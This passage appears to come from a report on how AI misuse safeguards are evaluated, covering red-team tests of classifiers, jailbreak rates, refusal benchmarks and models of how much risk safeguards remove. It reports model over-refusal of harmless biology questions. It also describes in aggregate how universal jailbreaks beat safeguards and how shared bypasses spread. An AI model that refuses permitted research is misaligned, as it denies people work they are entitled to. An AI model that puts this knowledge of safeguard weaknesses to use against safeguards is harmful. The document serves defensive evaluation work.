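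The Active Site trial met only part of that standard. Participants had models without safety filters, a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real attacker might lack. But they had only eight weeks, could work only during the sessions, and could not ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could spend a year on the work and hire a technician. The trial may therefore overstate or understate what a real novice could do.

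According to the NTI working group, a low score helps rule out a capability only if the test could have detected that capability and the evaluators got the model to perform at its best. The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can change its score, and evaluators do not always report that setting.

In an animal study, deaths in the placebo group confirm that the dose of spores was high enough to test the treatment. A capability trial could include a similar check, for example a third group of novices who can consult an experienced biologist. If few of these novices finished in eight weeks either, the task would be too hard for the trial to detect even very good help, and a low completion rate in the AI group would mean little. If most of them finished, a completion rate of 5 percent in the AI group would be much more reassuring.

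## Measuring how well AI safeguards hold

The investigators in the Active Site trial switched off the models' safety filters to find out what the models could do. Evaluators who test safeguards leave the filters on and measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model that could give it. A good result therefore doesn't show that the model itself is harmless. NTI points out that the result also applies only to the configuration the evaluators tested.

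In February 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a procedure for such tests, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans further tests to run after release, and argues that the evidence and the plan are enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to an imaginary developer in much more detail.

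### Stating the requirement

The institute suggests turning a rule for users into a requirement for the system. For example, if a developer's policy forbids using the model for cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent that use. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with almost no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

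Real requirements can be vaguer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had in mind attackers with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Experts had advised it that AI would mostly help with long, error-prone processes that require many exchanges with the model. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which keep working across many questions, and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up.

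This reasoning is sensible, but "robust" and "persistent" have no numerical thresholds, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure. Anthropic also withheld the details of its threat models (who might attack, with what resources and by what route) to avoid encouraging misuse. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the test requests match those models.

The requirement also has to change as models improve. By June 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Safeguards that stop a science graduate may not stop such attackers.

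### Describing the safeguards

The institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful help, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out. Maintenance safeguards keep both working over time. Protection against theft of the model is a separate subject.

For Opus 4, Anthropic used classifiers that blocked dangerous exchanges as they happened, at first only those about biological weapons. Slower but more accurate monitors checked conversations afterward, so they could discover a breach but not stop it at once. The company also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and worked with firms that look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It aimed to fix any problems within days to weeks. Organizations it had vetted could receive exemptions from some classifiers.

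Evaluators need this description to know what they have tested. A test of the classifiers alone leaves out whatever the monitors and bans would have added, and evaluators who test the public version learn nothing about the exempt users.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends several layers of safeguards that fail independently. If each of two layers misses 5 percent of attacks, and the misses are independent, only 0.25 percent of attacks get past both. If both layers miss the same attacks, 5 percent get through. Evaluators therefore have to test the layers together as well as separately.

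### Choosing requests and testers

The test requests should represent what an attacker would need to ask. Giving testers the real requests could spread dangerous information, so developers often substitute safer ones. Clymer and colleagues say the developer must justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards equally thoroughly to refuse both kinds of request. Extra training on the substitutes would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. If there are too many routes to harm to cover them all, the developer can choose requests that are especially close to legitimate work, which should be the hardest to block.

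The red team should be at least as capable as the expected attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors who have defeated safeguards before and give them whatever an attacker could get, including other AI models, a cash budget and any published description of the defenses. Contractors would earn a bonus for success, while bug bounty participants would be paid only if they succeeded. None of them should own shares in the developer, because shareholders gain if the model is released on time.

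The testers also have some advantages that attackers lack. They can start with the easiest requests, whereas someone making a weapon needs particular answers in a particular order. They also receive a score for each answer they submit, while the novices in the Active Site trial had nobody to tell them which advice was wrong.

### Scoring answers, bans and identity checks

Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. Partial credit is useful because getting past a filter often makes the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of jailbreak on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. Counting only blocked and unblocked requests would treat the two attacks as equally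 serious.

Evaluators still have to decide what counts as a dangerous answer. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set the threshold at half the score of an unprotected model. That threshold is reasonable, but an attacker might combine several answers that each fall just below it.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, evaluators don't ban anyone, but they tell testers when they have done something that would trigger a ban and add time to their scores. To estimate how much time to add, a second team tries to get past the identity checks to open new accounts, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a tester works for 40 hours and triggers five bans, and a new account takes six hours to obtain, the total is 70 hours. This method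 is practical, but the total will be too high if attackers get quicker at opening accounts with practice.

### What Anthropic's red teams found

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the company's first large test, in which 183 people spent two months trying to get a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten. The accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on the testers' self-reported hours.

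In a later public challenge, however, four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared newer designs with the earlier classifiers. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack produced dangerous answers to more than five of eight questions.

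| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The newer systems look about twice as strong, but the counts are small. If the system in the second row were no better than the earlier one, testers would still find two or fewer vulnerabilities by chance about one time in four. The earlier classifiers serve as a control, like the placebo group in an animal study. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in those classifiers, so the testers were evidently able to find some.

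The bounty participants were not the most capable people available. None of their attacks got the two-stage system in the last row to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert testers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would therefore have made the system seem stronger than it was.

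Anthropic's final design also went through more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak of that quality. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The strength of that evidence depends on who looked for jailbreaks, how long they looked, and what Anthropic counts as critical.

### Tests with fixed questions

Red teams are slow and expensive, so evaluators also use fixed sets of requests, which they can run on any model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. At the lower rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would still have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though one answer is far less useful than a universal jailbreak.

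The refusal rates that developers report for their models are hard to compare. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) cites Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 percent of bioweapons requests. That figure means little unless readers know how difficult the requests were and how many harmless ones the model refused.

SecureBio's benchmark *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It contains 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 249 of them for nearly everybody, and another 149 for the general public but not for verified researchers. It should answer the remaining 144, which are harmless. The team put every question to each of 52 models ten times, and a jury of three AI models judged whether each response contained what the user had asked for.

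Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest refusal rate among models with downloadable weights was 47.1 percent. These results cover only direct requests made in a single English message. Marshall and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or grade whether the answers were correct, so a model that gives useless answers scores as badly as one that gives accurate ones.

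An average score can also hide a weakness on a single topic. One topic accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous questions that the four best models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. An attacker interested in that topic would get little resistance from a model that scores 95 percent overall.

A model's rank also depends on which models it is compared with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a November score of 64.6 percent for the model Beam, which ranked second of 13. At least 16 of the 52 models in the earlier comparison had scored higher than that.

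FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tests how well models resist jailbreaks that are already easy to find. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes as a minimal standard that developers take reasonable, up-to-date measures against a specified set of these jailbreaks. In August, several leading models did not meet it. The standard is low, because a careful attacker would not stop at publicly known methods. Still, there is little reason to run a more expensive test on a model that fails it.

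### Refusing legitimate research

A model that refused everything would pass every test described so far except BioTIER's harmless questions. Most models answered more than 98 percent of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best at refusing dangerous questions, also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth. Their mistaken refusals clustered in topics that Marshall and colleagues had chosen because they were close to dangerous ones, so the figures overstate how often these models refuse ordinary biology questions.

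Developers usually measure false refusals on real traffic, where the rates look much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent for the earlier one. But most users never ask about biology. If 1 percent of exchanges concerned biology and all the flagged exchanges were among them, the system would flag one biology exchange in 20. A virologist would want to know the rate for virologists, which can't be determined from an average over all users.

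Safeguards can get stronger without causing more false refusals. Between May and July 2026, the share of BioTIER's dangerous questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its answers to the harmless ones hardly changed. Some developers accept more false refusals for a while. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and acknowledged that they would block some harmless work. The classifiers still had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

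### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attempt really has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

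*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, if 300 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard all fail, the safeguard's failure rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The same arithmetic makes 300 volunteers a rough minimum for the FDA. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 attempts, all unsuccessful.

Attackers' attempts are not independent, however, and testers' attempts rarely are either. Suppose ten people make 30 attempts each. If *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's attempts, the 300 attempts are worth roughly

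300 / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 19, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 14 percent. Fixed question sets have the same problem. BioTIER's ten repetitions of each dangerous question produce 3,980 responses per model, but the ten responses to one question tend to agree, and so do the responses to different questions on one topic.

Attackers' learning causes a different error. An attacker who fails finds out what the filter blocks and tries something else, but the rule assumes that later attempts have the same chance of success as earlier ones. In the Anthropic study, the only attack that got the system in the table's second row to answer all eight questions took 100 hours to find, so a test that gave each person 50 hours would have missed it.

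The number of attackers who have a working jailbreak depends most on whether they share what they find. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, an average of one attacker will have a working method. If anyone who finds one posts it online, there is a 63 percent chance that all 1,000 will have it until the developer fixes the weakness, which raises the average to 632.

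Anthropic's first two public tests show that a test in which no attack succeeds may be weak evidence that later attacks will fail. None of the 183 participants in the first test found a universal jailbreak, which puts the success rate below about 1.6 percent per person by the rule of three. At that limit, about five of the 339 people in the later challenge would be expected to succeed. The two systems were probably not identical, but finding one or two universal jailbreaks in the second test was compatible with finding none in the first.

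Clymer and colleagues record how many requests each tester fulfills over time, instead of a single failure rate. This shows how quickly the defense gives way under sustained effort, which is closer to what the developer needs to know. But the resulting curve still has to be extrapolated beyond the hours testers have worked, and it can't predict when somebody will publish a shortcut.

### Testing after release

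The institute's fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment. BioTIER shows why a single test before release isn't enough. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on July 2, 2026, only weeks after the first test, with the same questions and grading.

| Model | Dangerous questions refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
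| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

All four models still had the same names. Gemini's improvement came with a new filter outside the model. GPT-5.5 became more permissive even though OpenAI classed it as highly capable in biology and chemistry. By July, a buyer or regulator relying on the May figures would have been badly wrong about three of the four models.

In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the red team keeps working for as long as the model is available. It can search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. If the results suggest that the risk will exceed the developer's limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month period as an arbitrary placeholder. It might be short enough if an attacker needs many months of help, but far too long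 if the attacker needs only a few days.

When a test is repeated, a developer can tune its safeguards to it. If it trains a filter on everything the red team tries, the filter will improve against that team faster than against anyone else. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the red team's queries out of the training data, except when the developer fixes a weakness as it would in normal operation. SecureBio restricts access to BioTIER and withholds some questions. If a model did much better on the questions developers had seen than on the ones they hadn't, that would be good evidence of tuning.

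### Making the argument, and a common standard

In the last step, the developer explains why the evidence and the plan for further tests satisfy the requirement. The AI Security Institute recommends showing this argument to outside reviewers and suggests publishing a version with sensitive details removed. According to Clymer and colleagues, the argument depends on several claims that a reviewer can challenge separately: that the test requests represent the threat, that the testers are better than the attackers, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the model behaves the same way in testing and in deployment. Much of the support for these claims is expert judgment.

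The claim about matching safeguards can be false without anybody noticing. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues defend comparisons across models by citing earlier research, which found that the classifier was the main influence on how well the whole system holds. That may be right, but a more capable model might reveal more once somebody gets past the classifier. SecureBio tries to test models in a form as close as possible to the one the public will use. It also asks for versions without safety filters, to see what an attacker would gain by defeating them.

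Reviewers have had no agreed standard for such arguments. When Anthropic released Fable to the public, government officials who doubted its safeguards had to improvise and passed on their concerns informally, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. In the same month, June 2026, the research organization GovAI published seven recommendations for a standard in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It asks developers to report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for false positives. It also asks them to report how easily testers can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.

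The most useful proposal is to judge safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model. One result could not describe both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose safeguards differ. The same applies when a developer sells a model through several platforms or exempts some customers from its filters. Judging each configuration would require more testing, but a developer could reuse results wherever it can show that the safeguards are the same.

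GovAI also wants developers to say how they reassess safeguards after new findings and how their requirements will tighten as a model becomes more helpful to attackers, even before it crosses the next official threshold. Its last two recommendations, on legitimate science, are that developers give vetted researchers wider access as models become more capable and add other oversight wherever they relax the filters.

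GovAI acknowledges a gap in the recommendations. Today's tests concentrate on the model's own refusals and filters, and provide little evidence about identity checks or monitoring after release. GovAI sketches a way to combine all of these into a "safeguard level" for each deployment. A single level would be convenient for regulators, but it should not be an average, because excellent filters do not make up for poor identity checks if anyone can pose as a vetted researcher and have the filters switched off.

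## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A red team may find that an attacker needs a month of extra work to get 20 dangerous answers out of a protected model. The developer still has to decide whether that extra work would deter enough attackers to make the release acceptable. The AI Security Institute explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the safety case it helped Clymer and colleagues write was meant to find out what safeguard score a developer should require for a given level of risk.

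The method converts the time that safeguards add to an attack into expected harm per year. Animal data linked antibody levels to survival, but nobody has comparable data on attackers, so Clymer and colleagues have to build the link between delay and harm from separate estimates.

### What goes into the calculation

The method treats an attack as a project that a novice is more likely to succeed at the longer they work on it. An AI model shortens the work, and safeguards lengthen it again.

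| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| *D* | Average damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgment |
| *f*(*t*) | How common it is for attackers to spend time *t* before stopping | Expert judgment |
| *p*₀(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the AI model | Expert judgment |
| *p*₁(*t*) | The same chance with an unprotected model | Expert judgment, informed by capability tests |
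| *Q* | Requests an attacker makes per month to an unprotected model | Expert judgment, informed by capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Extra time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red-team tests, extrapolated |

Without the AI model, the expected harm per year is

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the average chance of success over all the lengths of time that attackers might spend, weighted by how common each one is. If *p*₂(*t*) is the chance of success with the protected model, the expected harm after release is

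*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

and the risk that the release adds is *R*₂ − *R*₀.

The developer does not estimate *p*₂ directly. It starts from the unprotected curve and stretches it. An attacker who has made *r* requests to an unprotected model has spent *r*/*Q* months and has a chance *p*₁(*r*/*Q*) of success. With safeguards, the same requests take *E*(*r*) months longer, so

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

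Suppose an attacker makes 20 requests a month, and the safeguards add a month's delay for every 20 requests. In six months with the protected model, the attacker then makes as much progress as in three months with an unprotected one. Some people are better at evading safeguards than others, so the full calculation uses a distribution of *E*(*r*), which the developer derives from many testers' results.

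### An invented example

The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. Ten people a year attempt an attack. Most stop after a month, some after three months and a few after a year. Safeguards double the time it takes to make any given amount of progress.

| Time spent | Share of attempts | Chance without AI | Chance with unprotected model | Chance with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
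| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.013** | **0.086** | **0.035** |

For the protected model, the last row is 10 × (0.6 × 0.0002 + 0.3 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.025), or about 0.035 successful attacks a year. The unprotected model would add 0.073 successful attacks a year to the 0.013 that would happen anyway. The protected model would add 0.022, so the safeguards remove about 70 percent of the added risk. If a successful attack killed 10,000 people on average, the protected model would add about 220 expected deaths a year. The developer would compare that figure with whatever limit it had set.

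The 70 percent does not depend on the number of attempts or the damage, because each multiplies every column by the same factor. A developer can therefore be more confident about the share of the risk it has removed than about the remaining risk, which is what the decision to release depends on.

The result also depends on how attackers lose the time. Suppose an attacker spends half a month finding a universal jailbreak and loses no more time after that. If the chances without safeguards change linearly between the example's points, the safeguards remove only about 19 percent of the added risk, because half a month hardly matters to someone who works for a year. This supports Anthropic's decision to focus on universal jailbreaks.

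The last equation needs a correction when safeguards are very strong. If safeguards multiplied the time needed by 12, the equation would give fewer than 0.003 successes a year, compared with 0.013 without AI. The release would appear to make the world safer by wasting attackers' time. A few attackers might waste a year this way, but most would presumably stop asking the model, so the developer should never use a chance of success lower than the chance without AI.

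### When a bypass becomes public

If somebody publishes a way to get around the safeguards without losing any time, the protected model becomes as useful to attackers as the unprotected one. In the example, expected successes rise from 0.035 to 0.086 a year, and the added risk more than triples. The rise is gradual because the safeguards have already slowed the attempts under way. Someone six months into a year-long attempt has made only three months' worth of progress and has six months of faster work left. By the end, that person has about a 3.8 percent chance of success, compared with 2.5 percent if the safeguards had held and 5 percent if they had never existed.

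Clymer and colleagues study this delay with a "what if" simulation. Attempts begin at random times, the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day, and every attacker then continues from the point they have reached at the rate expected without safeguards. With the values they chose, the risk crosses the developer's limit three months after the failure. A developer would therefore act in time if it noticed the problem within two months and repaired the safeguards or restricted access within one month of noticing.

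The same reasoning applied to the invented example, again with straight lines between the points, gives these results:

| Time since the bypass appeared | Added successes, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 |
| 1 month | 0.036 |
| 3 months | 0.054 |
| 12 months | 0.073 |

The developer has about two and a half months to respond if its limit is 0.05, and about two weeks if its limit is 0.03. A one-month response is too slow for the lower limit. The time available depends on how long attacks take and how far below its limit the developer started, so other developers cannot simply adopt the three-month figure.

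A developer's response time is therefore part of the evidence that its safeguards are good enough. Yet in the example safety case, the claim that the developer will respond within a month rests only on the developer's own policy. A reviewer should ask for records of when earlier bypasses appeared, when staff noticed them and when they fixed them. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers practice their response before release, and timed results from these drills would be useful evidence. Reviewers should examine detection as closely as repair, because if a bypass circulates privately for ten weeks before the company learns of it, a response that takes another month will come too late.

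Attackers keep the answers they got before the safeguards were repaired. The method assumes that attackers gain nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day, and the simulation assumes that a published bypass does not prompt anyone to start an attempt. A real attacker might spend a weekend collecting every answer they expected to need. A quick repair would still be worth making, because it would deny them help with problems that came up later, but it would achieve less than it does in the simulation.

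### The safety case built on the estimate

The main claim of the safety case is that the protected model does not add more risk than the limit allows. This depends on three other claims. The first is that the model can exceed that limit only by helping novices along one route to harm. The second is that the risk from that route will stay below the limit while the safeguards and the developer's policies are in place. The calculation, the simulation and the one-month response support this second claim. The third is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place or improve them.

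The first claim is demanding because each additional route needs a separate argument. For example, if a model can also help well-resourced experts, as Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could, the claim needs one about them.

An argument with many parts can also deserve less confidence than any one of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a seven-element fragment of a safety case and found that 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each element. The case by Clymer and colleagues has about ten claims that need their own evidence. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60 percent.

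That calculation is too harsh in one way, because a false claim need not push the risk over the limit. If the testers are slightly less skilled than the attackers, the estimate of *E*(*r*) is somewhat too high, but a developer with a wide margin can still be under the limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each quantity a range instead of a single value and running many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The final estimate then has a range too, and a reviewer can see how much of it lies above the limit.

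### How much is measurement and how much is judgment

Red teams measure only one of the seven inputs, the time lost to safeguards, and even that needs extrapolation. Capability tests inform two others, and the remaining four come from asking experts.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, illustrates how uncertain such answers are. He estimated the risk that a lone attacker would start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He assumed that AI enabled a further 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers plan. Without safeguards, the annual probability would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent (90 percent interval 0.15 to 13 percent), and expected deaths would be 14,000 a year (interval 1,200 to 305,000). Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave a lower median probability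 of 0.6 percent.

The upper end of Righetti's interval for deaths is about 250 times the lower end, whereas safeguards that remove 70 percent of the added risk cut that risk by a factor of about three. Unless the limit lies far outside the interval, uncertainty about the attackers will affect the conclusion much more than the red team's result does.

The experts' past forecasts give some reason for caution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of those surveyed thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. However, the institute's forecasters overestimated AI in the Active Site laboratory trial, so a developer cannot correct such estimates by adjusting them all in one direction.

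Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how the result of a repeated trial would change their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did and 1.3 percent if half did. A developer could repeat the trial with a new model and use these figures to estimate the risk, but they are opinions that nobody has checked against an outbreak.

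The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the effect of safeguards in the same way. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 percent, compared with 0.3 percent at baseline. The risk fell to 0.4 percent if developers also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. By their estimates, these measures together would remove about 90 percent of the added risk. The experts did not estimate the effect of AI safeguards separately from that of DNA screening, which would work whatever model the attacker used.

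Suitable experts are also scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its attack scenarios and used language models to simulate experts in the others. It also notes that rare, very large losses can account for much of the expected damage, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some amount. The 220 expected deaths in the invented example come from roughly a 2 percent chance per year of 10,000 deaths. A limit on expected deaths treats this risk the same as 220 separate deaths every year, but many governments would not.

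### Which assumptions are cautious

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. Several of their choices are conservative in this way, including using a skilled red team and assuming in the simulation that the safeguards fail completely.

Other assumptions could understate the risk:

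- The number of attempts stays the same whether or not the model is available. Righetti assumed that more capable AI would double the share of science graduates who try. If the protected model in the example doubled the attempts from 10 to 20, it would add 0.057 successes a year instead of 0.022.
- AI affects only how long the work takes. If it also helped someone make a more harmful weapon, *D* would rise.
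- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real attackers might ask the model only for what it gives up easily and find the rest elsewhere.

A developer can compensate by assuming more attempts or more damage per success. But if it does this with every input, the estimate may exceed the limit for almost any capable model and be useless for distinguishing good safeguards from bad ones. Clymer and colleagues recognize this danger and leave it for further research.

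The choice of baseline also matters, because attackers can use another developer's model instead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reported trying to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

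Clymer and colleagues measure added risk from the existing level, which could include the help that attackers already get from rival models. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models without safeguards. Each could argue that its model adds no risk because attackers would otherwise use the other one. Yet together the two models add 0.073 successes a year in the example. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a date before such models existed. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk similarly compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

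### Harms that need little time or few answers

Clymer and colleagues designed the method for attacks that take weeks or months. In the invented example, each answer requires about a day and a half of extra work from the attacker. An attacker who needs 100 answers is delayed by five months, which may well be decisive, but a three-day delay will make little difference to one who needs only two.

A quick attack may also be over before the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues leave this problem open, and it is most obvious in computer security. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that half of the software flaws exploited in 2025 were already being exploited by the day they were publicly disclosed. That figure covers ordinary software, not jailbreaks, but it suggests that a month would be far too long to leave a model open to people looking for software flaws.

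*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed security experts and forecasters about worms, which are programs that spread by themselves and damage data. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. Once somebody has released a worm, cutting off their access to the model will not stop it. For such attacks, the developer has to show that its safeguards block the first dangerous answer or that untrustworthy users cannot reach the model. An estimate of how long the safeguards would delay an attacker is of little help.

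### Applying the idea to current models

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation. It multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm for each kind of attack, then applies a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access.

By one estimate, public access to a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber damage. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level. Removing 70 percent of the added risk would fall far short, leaving about $20 billion a year in added damage. Working backward from a damage limit is useful because the developer can learn what the safeguards must achieve before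 anyone tests them.

The figures are rough. The release factors are the authors' guesses, and the calculation leaves out the help AI gives defenders. The $68 billion also scales with an estimate of current cyber damage, which is $500 billion a year with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Cyber damage at least occurs often enough for researchers to check forecasts against what happens, which Murray and colleagues consider one of the main advantages of numerical estimates. But the predicted increase is only about 14 percent of the current total, so uncertainty about that total could easily hide it unless somebody measures the damage the same way every year.

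Anterola and colleagues did not produce a figure for biological attacks. They had no record of sophisticated modern attacks from which to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the number of deaths, and they would get no data to correct a wrong guess unless such attacks began. They were also unsure how to combine the stages of an attack. If an attacker must pass every stage, the chances of passing each one are multiplied, so the hardest stage keeps the overall chance low. But if there are two independent ways past that stage, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the attacker has a 19 percent chance of passing it. An analyst who considered only one of them would underestimate the risk by almost half.

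A developer can still use the calculation to find out which judgments matter most. In the invented example, suppose 20 percent of attackers instead of 10 percent keep going for a year, and 50 percent instead of 60 percent stop after a month. The safeguards still remove about two-thirds of the added risk, but the amount that remains rises from 0.022 to 0.037 successes a year. A developer with a limit of 0.03 would need to know how patient attackers are before it could release the model, and it could not learn that from more red-teaming.

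## What laws and company policies ask for now

An estimate of added risk can settle a release decision only if there is a limit to compare it with. None of the main laws or company policies in late 2026 sets a numerical limit. The EU's code of practice and the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set a standard for safeguards in general terms such as "acceptable" or "adequate", and each developer is the first to judge whether it has met that standard. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure but set no standard for safeguards. The US federal government forced two models off the market in June 2026 under a standard it has not published.

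| Regime | Who judges the evidence | What safeguards must achieve | When | If they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer; the EU's AI Office can review | Keep risk within limits the developer set in advance | Before release, then continuously | No release; possible fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53 (California) | Nobody judges whether safeguards suffice | No set level; the developer must follow its own published framework | Disclosure by release, incident reports after | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
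| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Nobody judges whether safeguards suffice | No set level | Disclosure by release, incident reports after | Fines up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Anthropic's policy | A company officer | Match or exceed the company's ASL-3 protections | Before release, with periodic risk reports | The company decides |
| OpenAI's policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Before release | The company holds the model back |
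| Google DeepMind's policy | An internal governance body | Support a safety case the body finds adequate | Before general release | The company holds the model back |
| US federal practice | The Commerce Department and other agencies | Unpublished | Before and after release | Export controls, on the one known occasion |

### Europe's limits, set in advance

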